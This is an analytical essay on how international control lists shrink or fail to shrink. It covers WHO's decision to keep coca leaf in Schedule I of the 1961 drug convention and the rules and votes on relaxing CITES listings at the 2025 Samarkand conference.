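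The argument fails at the second step, because similar harm is only one of the two grounds for listing. Supporters of removal must also show that coca leaf cannot be converted into a listed drug. Bolivia addressed this in October, when it told the committee that isolating cocaine from the leaf is extraction, not chemical conversion, and that the two had been confused since 1961.

WHO replied that the difference between extraction and conversion does not matter. The committee accepted that, to a chemist, making cocaine from coca leaf is an extraction. But Mubangizi said that convertibility covers any process that turns one substance into a controlled one. He also appealed to the "spirit" of the Convention, arguing that governments should control anything people can easily change into a dangerous drug.

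One participant asked Mubangizi what evidence showed that keeping coca leaf in Schedule I would prevent cocaine production, which had risen enormously over the leaf's 60 years there. He replied that the increase was a reason to strengthen the controls, and that governments could not drop them just because they had failed to enforce them. That is reasonable, but it does not meet the counterfactual test. Rising production shows that the danger is real and that the present controls have not contained it, but not how much more cocaine there would be without the Schedule I listing. The committee's recommendation contains no estimate of that difference.

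### The dispute over convertibility

Jelsma and Walsh argue that the committee misread the Convention. In their view, a convertible substance is a precursor whose molecules a chemist can alter to produce a drug. Cocaine is already in the coca leaf, and solvents merely separate it from the rest of the plant. The French and Spanish texts of the treaty refer to a substance that can be "transformed", and WHO's own guidance covers convertible substances as part of precursor control.

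They also point out that the committee had reviewed poppy straw, cannabis, khat and kratom without using ease of extraction as a reason to list a plant. The 1971 Convention controls psilocybin and mescaline, which people can extract from mushrooms and cacti, but governments have never added the mushrooms or cacti themselves to its schedules.

WHO's reading makes practical sense, because it would be odd to control a chemical that needs a further reaction to become a drug but not a leaf that already contains the drug. Critics point out that the 1961 Convention deals with coca growing in separate articles, which require governments to license and supervise cultivation. The 1988 Convention also obliges governments to criminalise growing coca for cocaine. Jelsma and Walsh say that these duties would survive the leaf's removal from Schedule I. The critics have the stronger case on wording and past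 practice, and WHO did not publish legal reasoning that would settle the matter. Mubangizi said only that lawyers had advised the committee throughout.

If those duties survived, the committee's warning about public health would be much weaker, but removal might also achieve less than its supporters hoped. Jelsma and Walsh believe that after removal, governments could allow people to use the natural leaf for any purpose, under licence. The campaign group ENCOD disagreed at the October hearing, arguing that Article 2 applies the Schedule I controls to coca leaf, as it does to cannabis, whether or not the leaf is in the schedule, so removal would change only the terminology. ENCOD even thought removal could backfire, since countries might lose an exemption for industrial uses that applies only to listed drugs.

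The critics also dispute that extraction would be profitable outside the growing regions. Jelsma and Walsh calculate that a trafficker would need about 700,000 coca tea bags to make a kilogram of cocaine. The tea would cost almost $90,000 at Colombian shop prices and at least twice that at European prices, while a kilogram of cocaine sells wholesale in Europe for around $20,000. The estimate is rough, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off. The calculation does not apply to fresh leaves sold by the tonne near the fields. Whether coca leaf meets WHO's test can therefore depend on its form and where it is sold, which is an argument for exempting packaged products rather than removing the leaf from the list.

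### Indigenous rights

Andean and Amazonian Indigenous peoples have used coca in medicine, ritual and daily life for thousands of years. IDPC accuses the committee of giving no weight to these peoples' rights to self-determination, their natural resources and their traditional medicines. The UN human rights office had told the committee that the review should respect these rights, which are set out in a 2007 UN declaration, and that Indigenous people should participate meaningfully in it. According to Jelsma and Walsh, WHO treated Indigenous rights as outside the committee's mandate. They add that its secretariat excluded experts from the Andean region, and anyone with previous expertise on coca, on the grounds that they might have preconceived opinions.

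The committee recognised coca's cultural importance and noted that some countries exempt traditional use. Mubangizi said that a government could recognise coca as a traditional medicine and supply it legally under the existing rules. The United States similarly said that most traditional practices were medical or industrial and therefore legitimate under the Convention.

Jelsma and Walsh find this unconvincing. National exemptions do not protect traders who carry the leaf into Chile and Argentina, or Andean migrants, whom European authorities still prosecute for bringing in coca products for their own use. They also note that the United States and several EU countries objected when Bolivia sought a reservation to permit traditional use at home. These cases show that, even with the exemptions, Schedule I harms people who have nothing to do with cocaine.

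But this argument is about the harm that the control does, which neither listing ground takes into account. Even if the committee had fully accepted the argument, coca leaf could still have been convertible. Governments that want the rights argument to decide the matter will probably have to make it elsewhere, through reservations, agreements among themselves or an amendment to the treaty.

### Answering the ground for the listing

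A case for removal has to address the reason the item is listed. Studies of a drug's users are the right evidence when the drug is listed because it harms them, but they are largely irrelevant when it is listed because it can be converted into a dangerous one. The case would then need evidence that the conversion has become difficult or unprofitable, that the end product is no longer dangerous, or that other rules already prevent the conversion. The Convention's definition of coca leaf already makes one exception of this kind by excluding leaves from which all the cocaine and related alkaloids have been removed.

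Coca chewers can show that their habit is mild, but they have no influence over world demand for cocaine, and the case for controlling the leaf grows with that demand. Schedule I also does not record why each substance is listed, so the reason that supporters of removal have to rebut can change. Bolivia and Colombia largely rebutted the 1950s claim that coca chewing is a dangerous addiction, but the committee kept the leaf in Schedule I for another reason.

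## How CITES moves a species down or off its appendices

Unlike the 1961 drug convention, CITES has written rules for relaxing a control. A party that wants to move a species to a weaker appendix, or off the appendices, must show that the species no longer meets the criteria for its present listing. The party must then satisfy a separate set of precautionary measures, which can be harder. The peregrine falcon lives on every continent except Antarctica and no longer meets the criteria for Appendix I, but in 2025 the parties refused to move it down.

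### The criteria for each appendix

The rules are in Resolution Conf. 9.24, which the parties adopted in 1994 and have amended several times. Their 2025 conference in Samarkand applied the 2016 revision (Rev. CoP17). The previous revision, CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)*, sets out the criteria in detail, and the main safeguards have the same paragraph numbers in both.

A species belongs in Appendix I if it is threatened with extinction and trade affects or may affect it. A wild population counts as threatened if it is small and has some further weakness, such as falling numbers, or if its range is restricted and fragmented. A marked decline also counts, whether past, ongoing or projected, but a past decline must have the potential to resume. As a rough guide, a historical decline is marked if the population has fallen to between 5% and 30% of its original level, depending on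 the species' biology.

Under the trade criterion, a species may be "affected by trade" even if no one is trading it yet, as long as there is demonstrable potential demand abroad that could harm it in the wild. This matters for removal because a ban can reduce recorded trade to almost nothing while people still want to buy the species.

A species belongs in Appendix II if trade controls are necessary to keep it from becoming eligible for Appendix I in the near future, or to keep harvesting from threatening its survival. Both criteria are forms of the counterfactual test, so a large population is not enough to justify deletion if the permits are keeping it large.

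Parties can also list a species in Appendix II under the look-alike rule, if its specimens in trade resemble those of another listed species so closely that enforcement officers are unlikely to tell them apart. Like coca leaf, a look-alike species is listed because of its relation to something else, so evidence that the species is doing well does not address the reason for the listing.

CITES requires better evidence to relax a control than to impose one. Parties can list a species because of a decline that they infer or project. To move one out of Appendix I, they need sufficient data to demonstrate that it does not meet the criteria, so a species with no population count stays there.

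### The precautionary measures in Annex 4

A species must fail the criteria to move down or off the appendices, and even with good data it may do so "only in accordance with" the precautionary measures in Annex 4 of the resolution. When the parties are unsure about a species' status or the effect of trade, Annex 4 requires them to act in the best interest of the species' conservation, with measures proportionate to the risk.

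A species in Appendix I cannot normally leave the appendices directly. The parties must first move it to Appendix II and monitor the effect of trade for at least two intervals between conferences. Conferences take place every two or three years, so this usually takes four to six years. The Guadalupe fur seal moved to Appendix II in 2025, and the next conference is due in 2028. If the one after that takes place in 2031, the parties could not remove the seal from the appendices before then. The delay lets them see how the species fares under weaker controls.

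The move from Appendix I to Appendix II needs at least one of these safeguards:

- There is no international demand for the species, and moving it is unlikely to stimulate trade in any other Appendix I species or cause enforcement problems for one.
- The species is likely to be in demand, but the conference is satisfied that its range states, the countries where it lives, are applying the treaty and have appropriate enforcement.
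- The proposal includes an export quota or another special measure, and effective enforcement is in place.

CITES has a separate downlisting route for ranching, in which people rear animals taken from the wild. For any other species that people want to buy, the parties must consider both enforcement quality and population size.

A party that has entered a reservation on a species cannot propose moving that species from Appendix I to Appendix II unless it agrees to withdraw the reservation within 90 days of the change. Without this rule, a state could ask others to weaken a control that it does not apply.

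The main rule for deleting a species from Appendix II is that the parties should keep it listed if deletion would be likely to make it qualify again in the near future. They should also keep it listed if, within the last two intervals between conferences, the CITES review of significant trade has recommended action to improve its status.

The rule about species that would soon qualify again is another form of the counterfactual test. The European Union (2019) adopted a similar principle in its negotiating mandate, under which its position should take account of what CITES controls can contribute to improving a species' conservation status. The principle is hard to apply because the parties have to predict how traders will behave after a species is deleted.

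### Thirteen proposals to loosen controls

Parties submitted 51 proposals for Samarkand, including thirteen to loosen a control by deleting a species or population, moving it to Appendix II, or widening what countries could trade. The parties adopted five of the thirteen, according to the results in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

| Species | Change sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bontebok | Delete from Appendix II | Adopted |
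| Saiga antelope (Kazakhstan) | Lift the zero quota on commercial exports from the wild | Adopted with added safeguards |
| Guadalupe fur seal | Move from Appendix I to II | Adopted |
| Caribbean monk seal | Delete from Appendix I | Adopted |
| Parlatore's podocarp | Move from Appendix I to II | Adopted with a zero quota on commercial exports from the wild |
| Giraffe (eight southern African countries) | Delete from Appendix II | Rejected |
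| Southern white rhino (Namibia) | Allow trade in horn | Rejected, 31 to 70 |
| Black rhino (Namibia) | Move from Appendix I to II and allow trade in horn | Rejected, 28 to 80 |
| African elephant (Namibia) | Allow trade in ivory stocks | Rejected, 22 to 81 |
| Peregrine falcon | Move from Appendix I to II | Rejected, 61 to 74 |
| American ginseng | Exempt packaged slices of cultivated root | Rejected |
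| Red doussié, a timber tree (six countries) | Delete from Appendix II | Rejected, 49 to 56 |
| African padauk, a timber tree (seven countries) | Delete from Appendix II | Rejected, 51 to 57 |

This count leaves out two adopted proposals that mainly reworded existing annotations, one on elephants and one on aloe and candelilla products. Including them would make it seven out of fifteen. By comparison, the parties decided 35 proposals to list species or tighten controls and adopted 32, some in a weaker form.

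Commercial demand largely explains which of the thirteen proposals succeeded. All eight rejected proposals concerned something people already buy. Of the five species whose proposals passed, the monk seal is extinct, the fur seal is hardly traded, and the podocarp was given a zero quota. Bontebok exports are only 100 to 300 specimens a year. The saiga is the exception because its horn has a substantial market, and the parties attached strict conditions to that trade.

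### A recovered seal and an extinct one

The Guadalupe fur seal was hunted so intensively that it was presumed extinct by the late 1920s, but a small colony was found on Mexico's Guadalupe Island in 1954. A panel of Norway's scientific authority for CITES assessed all the proposals for the Samarkand meeting in *Assessment of listing proposals submitted for CITES CoP20* (de Boer, Blaalid and colleagues, 2025). The report describes the colony's growth from about 200 seals to between 34,000 and 44,000, and the panel concluded that the species no longer met any Appendix I criterion.

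The fur seal population is still only about a fifth of its size before hunting, which falls within the guideline for a marked historical decline. However, the main colony has been growing by 10–11% a year, and both Mexico and the United States ban hunting, so there is little reason to expect the decline to resume. Only 15 trade transactions have been recorded since 2005, most of them for science, so the seal fits the safeguard for species that are not in demand. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, still opposed moving it down.

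Mexico and the United States, which had proposed the fur seal's transfer, also wanted to delete the Caribbean monk seal. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has classed the monk seal as extinct on its Red List of threatened species since 1994. Under the older revision of the resolution, a "possibly extinct" species should stay in Appendix I if trade could affect it after a rediscovery. The fur seal's history supports this precaution.

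De Boer and colleagues found that deleting the monk seal met the more detailed conditions in the 2016 revision, although the Bulletin reports that Mexico cited the seal's "likely extinction", which might suggest that the parties broke this rule. The species was extinct, there was no trade, the other monk seals would stay in Appendix I, and a note in the appendices would explain the exception. A CITES committee paper added that most countries where the seal might have lived already have rules on protecting marine mammals. The seal did not have to spend two intervals in Appendix II, where there would have been nothing to monitor.

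### The bontebok: recovery with qualifications

The bontebok followed the two-step route that Annex 4 prescribes. It entered Appendix I in 1975, moved to Appendix II in 1981 and left the appendices in 2025. Fewer than 20 were alive in the early 1900s, so its survival is a success for South African conservation.

The bontebok has only partly recovered. Fewer than 1,000 genetically pure bontebok live in their natural range, the coastal lowlands of the Western Cape. About three-quarters of South Africa's bontebok live elsewhere, many on private farms where they interbreed with the blesbok, a common relative. IUCN still classes the bontebok as vulnerable.

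The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Provisional U.S. Positions* (2025) concluded that the bontebok still met the criteria for Appendix II within its natural range. The agency tentatively supported removing it from the appendix anyway because South Africa had several safeguards of its own. But the agency was concerned that South Africa had not finished a plan for managing the scattered herds as one population, and it was unsure whether deletion would increase demand for animals from the natural range.

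De Boer and colleagues supported deletion for a different reason. They found that trade did not threaten the bontebok, whose main problems are habitat loss and interbreeding. Most trophy hunting happens outside its natural range, and numbers inside that range have been stable since 2004. They therefore thought the species unlikely to qualify for listing again soon. Deletion would also spare ranchers and officials the paperwork for hybrids of no conservation value.

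The Norwegian reasoning fits the resolution better, because the Appendix II criteria concern harm that trade controls can prevent. On the American view, the animal still met the criteria, and the parties delisted it because they trusted the country that manages it. The Bulletin records no objection from any party.

### The peregrine falcon: safe but still in Appendix I

The pesticide DDT thinned peregrines' eggshells and caused severe declines, but populations recovered after governments banned it in the 1970s. IUCN now rates the species Least Concern worldwide. Canada and the United States proposed moving the peregrine to Appendix II, and their proposal, in CITES's *Consideration of Proposals for Amendment of Appendices I and II* (2025), presents the transfer as consistent with Annex 4.

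De Boer and colleagues agreed that the peregrine met none of the biological criteria and that current levels of trade did not threaten it. But they found that the proposal broke the rules because it met none of the safeguards. Demand was high. Countries recorded commercial trade in 13,390 live peregrines between 1975 and 2020, and falconry is a deep-rooted tradition in the Gulf. The original proposal did not include an export quota. The remaining safeguard relies on enforcement by the range states, and there was ample evidence of illegal trapping and trade in the Middle East and parts of Asia.

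At the conference, New Zealand suggested a zero export quota for commercial trade in wild birds, and the sponsors accepted it. The quota strengthened their case but did not settle it, because a quota also requires effective enforcement, and someone who can pass off a wild falcon as captive-bred can evade it.

Kuwait, the United Kingdom and China supported the transfer. The EU, Djibouti and Argentina objected that there was too little global data. BirdLife International, which assesses birds for the Red List, acknowledged that some of the data behind its 2021 assessment was poor but said that current evidence still pointed to least concern. The transfer failed in a secret ballot, with 61 of the 135 votes for or against, short of the 90 needed for a two-thirds majority.

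Supporters had made much the same case in 2016, when Canada first proposed the change. In *Peregrine falcon down-listing an opportune time to reflect on CITES convention*, Lombard (2016) argued on behalf of falconers that the species had improved so dramatically that Appendix II was more appropriate. IWMC, a group that favours sustainable use of wildlife, judged the 2016 proposal entirely consistent with Annex 4 in its *Table of Recommendations on Proposals* (2021).

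The two sides disagree mainly about how much enforcement is enough. The peregrine's range includes 196 countries. If every one of them must enforce CITES well, a widespread species will be harder to move down than a rare one that lives in a single country that enforces it well, even though a wide range helps make a species safe. A more reasonable test would consider enforcement only in the countries where trappers and dealers operate. The peregrine might still fail that test, since those are the countries that worried the Norwegian panel.

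### Giraffes, timber and the look-alike rule

The proposal to delete giraffes from Appendix II covered the populations of eight southern African countries. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service found that these populations did not meet the criteria for Appendix II and that deletion would probably not cause them to meet the criteria again soon. WWF agreed that they were generally well managed and stable or increasing, but it opposed deletion because it objected to split-listing, which means listing only some populations of a species. The resolution discourages split-listing because officers would have to know where an animal came from.

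This is a practical problem for giraffes. IFAW's *CITES CoP20*, a briefing from an animal welfare group, points out that most giraffe specimens in trade are bones or bone carvings, which would be difficult to tell apart by population. The American agency replied that recorded trade from outside southern Africa was very small, so confusion would not matter much. Senegal, Benin, Niger, Rwanda and others were unconvinced, and the proposal failed.

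Central African states met the same objection over red doussié and African padauk. The parties had put a large group of timber trees in Appendix II only in 2022, and the states where these two grow wanted their own populations removed. They described the padauk populations as robust and sustainably managed. They also cited improvements in wood identification technology in response to the look-alike rule.

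The EU, Kenya and the United Kingdom replied that officers could not readily get access to that technology. Access matters because the rule depends on what the people inspecting a shipment can recognise, and a laboratory test is of little help at a port that cannot use it. Because the proposals covered only certain countries, an officer would have needed to establish where the tree grew as well as its species. The United States added that species-specific data on padauk were lacking. De Boer and colleagues found that neither timber proposal met the requirements, and neither won even a simple majority.

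The American proposal on ginseng failed because of a similar worry. Canada, Indonesia and the EU feared that exempting packaged slices of cultivated root would let traders pass off other ginseng as exempt. In all these cases, opponents could object to removal even if they accepted that the exporters' own stocks were healthy.

The look-alike argument was less effective as a reason for new listings. The parties voted 100 to 35 against listing all freshwater eels of the genus *Anguilla*, although the EU argued that they were hard to distinguish, especially when young. They listed the rose hair tarantula only after the proposal's sponsors had dropped 14 similar species. The United Kingdom wanted a study of the look-alike rule, but opponents said the study would take up the Secretariat's resources. A version of the request received 79 votes to 40, one vote short of a two-thirds majority.

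### Rhino horn and ivory

Namibia's three proposals would have let it sell rhino horn and ivory from registered stocks. Its white rhinos and elephants were already in Appendix II, but annotations ruled out the sales it wanted. Its black rhinos were still in Appendix I. For horn, Namibia offered to exclude seized items and horn of unknown origin, to require certificates from the rhino DNA database RHODIS, and to sell only to countries whose controls the CITES Secretariat had verified. It also offered to limit the white rhino trade to 200 kg a year.

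Supporters of one or more of the proposals included Botswana, Eswatini, Zimbabwe and Japan. Namibia reported that its white rhinos had increased from 16 in 1975 to 1,500 in 2024. It said conservation money was running out and that sales would help replace it. Supporters also argued that trade restrictions were supposed to be temporary, and that keeping them after a recovery punished the countries that had achieved it. In its *CoP20 Voting Guide* (2025), FACE, the European hunters' federation, similarly urged parties to highlight conservation successes and support proposals to reduce restrictions.

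Opponents, including Kenya, Senegal and the EU, feared that legal sales would stimulate demand and give smugglers cover, leading poachers to kill more animals in other countries. Kenya, Benin and Niger stressed that one country's healthy population did not justify putting endangered populations elsewhere at risk. Many delegates were thinking of a legal ivory sale in 2008, which some blame for an increase in poaching. Others dispute that the sale caused the increase, but another legal sale could harm other countries rather than Namibia.

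The United States also judged that, under the basic criteria, the black rhino still belonged in Appendix I because its wild population was small and highly vulnerable to drought and poaching. It could not establish that management, enforcement or the proposed special measures were adequate for either the black rhino or the ivory proposals. It was willing to support trade in white rhino hunting trophies, but not in horn.

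De Boer and colleagues reached no firm conclusion on any of the three proposals. They noted that Namibia had not reported its horn stockpiles to the Secretariat in 2023 or 2024, and that most horn in trade came from poached animals. The missing reports weaken the case for sales from registered stocks, because outsiders need reliable stock figures to detect illegal horn mixed in with legal horn.

Namibia's argument about funding is harder to fit into the rules. A paper that CITES published for the 2022 conference criticized the listing criteria for leaving out livelihoods and food security, even though the resolution's preamble mentions socio-economic factors. Annex 4 likewise has no safeguard based on a country's need for revenue, but it does require good management and enforcement, which cost money. If Namibia is right that its funds are running out, keeping the ban could weaken the protection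 that any future downgrade would depend on.

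## Why control lists rarely shrink

At their Samarkand meeting, the parties to CITES added 77 species to the appendices and deleted two animals, the bontebok and the extinct Caribbean monk seal. Control lists in other treaties also tend to gain more items than they lose. A list can grow even under sound rules if new hazards keep appearing and the old ones last.

### What counts as a ratchet

A control list has a ratchet if adding an item is easier than removing one when the evidence is equally strong. For example, a list would have a ratchet if good evidence that a species was in danger got it listed 80% of the time, but equally good evidence that the danger had passed got it removed only 20% of the time. If both rates were 80% but species rarely recovered, the list would still grow, but only because the species on it remained in danger.

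A low removal rate can mean that few items stop needing control, or that the parties rarely remove those that do. If the parties never remove an item by mistake, the share of items that ever leave a list equals the share that stop needing control multiplied by the fraction of those that the parties remove. A removal rate of 2% could therefore mean that 2% of items stopped needing control and the parties removed them all, or that 40% stopped needing control and the parties removed one in twenty of those.

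### Fifty years of CITES listings

The best count comes from *Fifty years of CITES listings* (Watters and Cassey, 2026), which covers every proposal since 1975 to add new species to Appendix I or II and tracks later transfers and deletions. About 41,400 species were listed by 2025. Around 85% of listings dated from before 1977, when there were no formal biological or trade criteria. Fewer than 2% of listed species had ever been removed, and no species listed in roughly the past 30 years had been downgraded or removed.

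These percentages depend heavily on the listing of whole groups, such as a genus or a family. Group listings account for half of the species in Appendix I and 99% of those in Appendix II. Without orchids, which the parties list as a family, the shares are still 37.9% and 89%. *A theory of change to improve conservation outcomes through CITES* (2025) puts the number of species in Appendix II at 39,230, so only about 390 are listed individually. Deleting all 390 would shrink the appendices by less than 1%. The 85% figure probably also reflects a few early decisions on very large groups. Counting each group as one listing would better show how the parties behave.

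Group listings do not affect the finding about the past 30 years, because the count is zero whether a group is counted as one listing or many. But removals usually come long after listing. A notice from Australia's Department of the Environment and Water Resources (2007) records the deletion of the New River agave and a wildflower called Oconee bells, both listed since 1983, and of three cactus genera listed since 1975. The bontebok's removal took 50 years. Many species listed since the mid-1990s may not have had time to recover, and the parties chose them under stricter criteria. Time is not the whole explanation, however, since in 2025 the parties refused to delete giraffe populations listed in 2019 and timber populations listed in 2022.

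Watters and Cassey also found that 77% of resubmitted listing proposals eventually succeeded, typically after three or four conferences. Supporters of a listing can therefore lose several times and still win, and the listing then stays in place without further effort. Supporters of removal can also try again, but proposals to reopen the ivory and rhino horn trade have failed for at least a decade, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Wildlife trade researchers call for reforms* (2025).

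No comparable count appears to exist for the drug conventions or the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemical weapons schedules have changed only once, in 2019, which is too little to compare how often items are added and removed. The drug schedules have grown much more than they have shrunk. *Scheduling medicines as controlled substances* (2020) cites critics who see a "regulatory panic" and biases that put too many substances under control. But it also describes how China gave up an attempt to schedule the anaesthetic ketamine in 2015 for lack of support.

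### Does the two-thirds rule cause it?

CITES requires a two-thirds majority both to tighten controls and to loosen them. On 26 November, a committee rejected one proposal of each kind by similar margins (Harris, Botchwey and colleagues, 2025, *CITES CoP20 Highlights*). The EU's proposal to list guggul, a shrub used in incense and traditional medicine, in Appendix II received 69 votes to 42, or 62.2%. Argentina's proposal to downgrade Parlatore's podocarp, a conifer, from Appendix I to Appendix II received 69 votes to 38, or 64.5%.

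Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal needs at least two votes in favour for every vote against. The proposal to loosen the control on the podocarp had 38 votes against it, so it needed 76 in favour and fell seven short. It came closer to passing than the proposal to add a control on guggul, which needed 84 and fell fifteen short.

The podocarp downgrade and the guggul listing both came back before the full conference on 5 December. Pakistan proposed exempting finished guggul products packaged for retail sale, and the amended listing passed by 79 votes to 39, or 66.9%. It would have failed if one supporter had switched sides. The podocarp was downgraded by consensus, with a zero export quota. The podocarp's earlier 64.5% and guggul's 66.9% come from different stages, so they don't show that the downgrade was harder to pass. Compared at the same stage, the downgrade did better.

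The other votes were less even. The table sorts every proposal that went to a recorded vote by the result of its first recorded vote. Most of the figures are from *Summary of the 20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties* (Harris, Botchwey and colleagues, 2025). The giraffe result, 49 to 48 with 38 abstentions, is from a report by the campaign group Robin des Bois, *Review of Saturday, November 29, 2025* (2025).

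| Share in favour at the first vote | Proposals to list or tighten | Proposals to loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds or more | Oceanic whitetip shark, gulper sharks, wedgefishes, giant guitarfishes | None |
| More than half, less than two-thirds | Guggul, striped hyena, rose hair tarantula | Parlatore's podocarp, giraffe |
| Less than half | Rattlesnakes, sea cucumbers, eels | Red doussié, African padauk, peregrine falcon, white rhino, black rhino, African elephant |

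A simple majority would have rescued three of the ten proposals to tighten controls and two of the eight to loosen them. The other six would still have failed, so the voting rule cannot be the main reason for the lopsided result. Most of the difference arose before anyone voted. The parties decided 35 proposals to tighten controls and only 13 to loosen them, and 25 of the 35 passed without a recorded vote on the proposal itself. Japan disagreed with listing the okapi and the whale shark in Appendix I but chose not to block consensus.

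The drug conventions provide similar evidence. The 1961 Convention allows a simple majority to remove a drug from its schedules, but they have not shrunk much because WHO must recommend a removal first.

A two-thirds rule protects whatever is already in place. In 2025, 48 of the 97 votes on giraffes were for keeping the listing, which was enough to keep it but far too few to have listed giraffes for the first time. If concern peaks when the parties list a species and then fades, the species stays listed until support for the controls falls to a third or less. The rule makes it equally hard to add a species, so it produces a ratchet only when something else pushes items onto the list.

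Large blocs matter for the same reason. In the vote on red doussié, 36 opponents were enough to block deletion. According to Robin des Bois' *Four pieces of good news and one piece of bad news*, all 27 EU countries opposed deletion, so they needed only nine more votes. The same 27 votes have much less effect when the EU proposes a listing, and its proposals on eels and sea cucumbers both failed.

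### Stricter tests for leaving

CITES controls are easier to add than to relax because the rules require extra evidence for relaxing them. This requirement is especially strict for the oldest listings. PBS's *Protecting species* notes that animals were on the appendices for many different reasons when the treaty took effect in 1975. Any species that was listed without a formal test must now pass one, and meet the safeguards in Annex 4, before it can be removed.

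A lack of data led to a new control on the striped hyena and kept a trade ban on the podocarp, although one proposal was to tighten controls and the other to loosen them. Tajikistan wanted the hyena in Appendix I, but many delegates thought the evidence too weak. The parties settled on Appendix II, partly so that the countries where it lives could collect more data on trade. For the podocarp, the United States objected that too little was known about the Bolivian population, and the downgrade passed only with a zero quota, which Bolivia said would allow time for studies.

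Parties do not apply the criteria mechanically. Watters and Cassey found that support from the CITES Secretariat and from IUCN and the trade monitoring group TRAFFIC strongly predicted whether parties adopted Appendix II proposals, but parties adopted many listings without it. Lists can also keep growing without strict exit criteria, as the 1961 drug schedules have done without a separate test for removal.

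### Blame and symbolism

Harris and colleagues describe the parties as "haunted by the specter" of the 2008 ivory sale. Officials may fear blame if they lift a control and poaching follows, but the votes only weakly support this explanation. The proposals on ivory, rhino horn, giraffes and the peregrine all failed even though the ballots were secret and no government had to answer publicly for voting yes. The proposals on red doussié and padauk did better than those on ivory and horn, even though outsiders could see how countries voted. The species are too different for a clean comparison, but fear of being named does not seem to be decisive. Delegates may still vote no because they worry about causing harm, which is a better reason than fear of blame.

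A listing can also signal concern for a species, so removing the species can look like a loss of concern. *Think Before You Act* (2021) argues that the 2019 giraffe listing, which conservationists celebrated, did little for giraffes because habitat loss, civil unrest and local hunting threaten them far more than international trade does. It adds that delegates regularly discuss the "signals" a decision will send to poachers and traders, although the listing criteria do not mention such signals. *Speciesism and the Wildlife Trade* similarly finds that a species' charisma and market value, as well as its survival status, influence how it moves between appendices.

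Zero quotas partly test whether parties resist downgrading a species because of the label, since they allow the label to change while keeping most of the ban. When West African states proposed a zero quota for giant guitarfishes in Appendix II, Canada, Japan and China complained that it would in effect put the fish in Appendix I. If the label mattered most, parties would resist moving a species down even with a zero quota. They accepted such a move for the podocarp but refused it for the peregrine. Opponents of the peregrine transfer also had practical worries about data and enforcement, so symbolism probably matters for some famous animals but does not explain the general pattern.

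### Who gains, and who pays for the evidence

Researchers whose work the Oxford Martin School describes argue that environmental and animal rights groups have enough influence at CITES to override scientific advice. Each country has one vote, however many elephants or rhinos it looks after, and the countries that want to trade are permanently in the minority. *Think Before You Act* contrasts the large network of animal protection groups at CITES meetings with the few representatives of people who live alongside the wildlife. *Reducing the uncertainty of CITES listing decisions* found that fewer than 2% of proposals from 2007 to 2025 involved consultation with Indigenous peoples and local communities, and fewer than 1% involved consultation with resource users or industry.

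Some interest groups oppose listing, however. Opponents of the eel and sea cucumber listings won easily, citing harm to livelihoods in the case of eels. Violin and bow makers opposed moving brazilwood to Appendix I. The parties kept it in Appendix II, with a zero quota on commercial trade in wild wood and an exemption for musicians travelling with their instruments. Organised groups seem to affect individual decisions more than the overall direction of the lists.

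Lack of money can keep a species listed, because downgrading it requires someone to count it, study the trade and write a proposal. *A theory of change* names a lack of staff, money and technical resources as the main obstacle to implementing CITES, and most parties are developing countries. CITES dropped the medicinal yam *Dioscorea deltoidea* from a review of its listing because no one volunteered to do the work during two successive periods between conferences.

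*Reducing the uncertainty* found that weak evidence is a problem for listing proposals too, so the cost of research alone does not explain why lists rarely shrink. It does when combined with the incentive to propose a change. People who want to sell a species will pay for a proposal to remove it, but these proposals usually fail because the species is in demand. If nobody wants to sell it, removal is easy to justify but brings hardly any benefit. The Guadalupe fur seal was one of the few cases where governments did the work anyway. This explains both the small number of removal proposals and their high failure rate, and it fits the Samarkand results better than the voting rule or the fear of blame does.

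Control lists may shrink even less often in future. Watters and Cassey found that listing proposals have shifted from birds and mammals towards sharks and rays, reptiles and timber. People trade many of these species heavily, so even after a species recovered, a proposal to relax its controls would face the objection that demand is still high.

### The case for leaving listings alone

Parties could be right to remove so few items. Hazards such as demand for ivory last for decades, and many species breed slowly. The controls may also be working. New Lines Magazine's *The politics of wildlife protection* cites a 2023 study suggesting that populations of listed animals rose by around 66% in the 20 years after listing. *A theory of change* objects that other conservation measures may have contributed to the gains the study credits to CITES. But if even half of the increase was due to CITES, many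 species that look safe would fail the counterfactual test.

A careful conference would remove few species even without any bias, because a wrong removal could lead to extinction. Keeping a plant that nobody trades on the list imposes almost no burden. The CITES appendices may also be too short. The University of Oxford's *More than 900 at-risk animal and plant species not covered* describes research that found hundreds of threatened species in international trade without CITES protection.

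The parties do sometimes relax controls when the case is good. They lifted the trade ban on vicuñas, small relatives of the llama, after the animals recovered, and Andean communities now run a successful programme to use them sustainably. In 2016 they deleted the wood bison from Appendix II by consensus. The Government of Canada's *Outcomes of species proposals* (2016) explains that the bison no longer met the criteria and that Canadian laws already controlled hunting and trade. Kazakhstan's saiga antelopes increased from 21,000 in 2003 to nearly 4 million in 2025, and the parties reopened trade in their horn, although Mongolia objected.

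This defence is strongest for species that few people trade and weakest where controls affect people's incomes. *Think Before You Act* describes how the Philippines banned trade in seahorses listed in Appendix II. Fishing continued, a black market developed, prices rose and new fishers joined in. Appendix II allows trade with permits, so the ban was the country's own choice, but such responses are among the harms of a listing. Ten southern African countries have threatened to leave CITES over ivory and rhino horn. If they left, the treaty would no longer bind countries with some of the largest elephant and rhino populations, so refusing every removal also carries a risk for conservation.

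### What data would settle the question

Settling the matter would require knowing what share of current listings the parties could remove without harm and what share of past removals did harm.

Many Appendix I species are not classed as threatened on IUCN's Red List, according to *The entanglement between the IUCN Red List and international biodiversity law*, but this does not show how many listings are still justified. The appendices are about trade and need not match the Red List, and some of those species may be safe because they are listed. A better method would be to draw a random sample of listings, counting each group listing once, and ask independent assessors whether they would support each one as a new proposal. The assessors would also have to estimate how much trade would follow if the controls ended. *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red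 List* offers a starting point, because it separates species threatened by trade from those in danger for other reasons.

For the second figure, researchers could use CITES's dated register of current and former listings. They could check how many removed species or groups the parties later relisted, and compare populations and trade after removal with those of similar species that stayed listed. If a large share of current listings proved unnecessary and very few removals had gone wrong, the ratchet would be doing real damage. If nearly all listings were still needed, the appendices would be long because the hazards have lasted.

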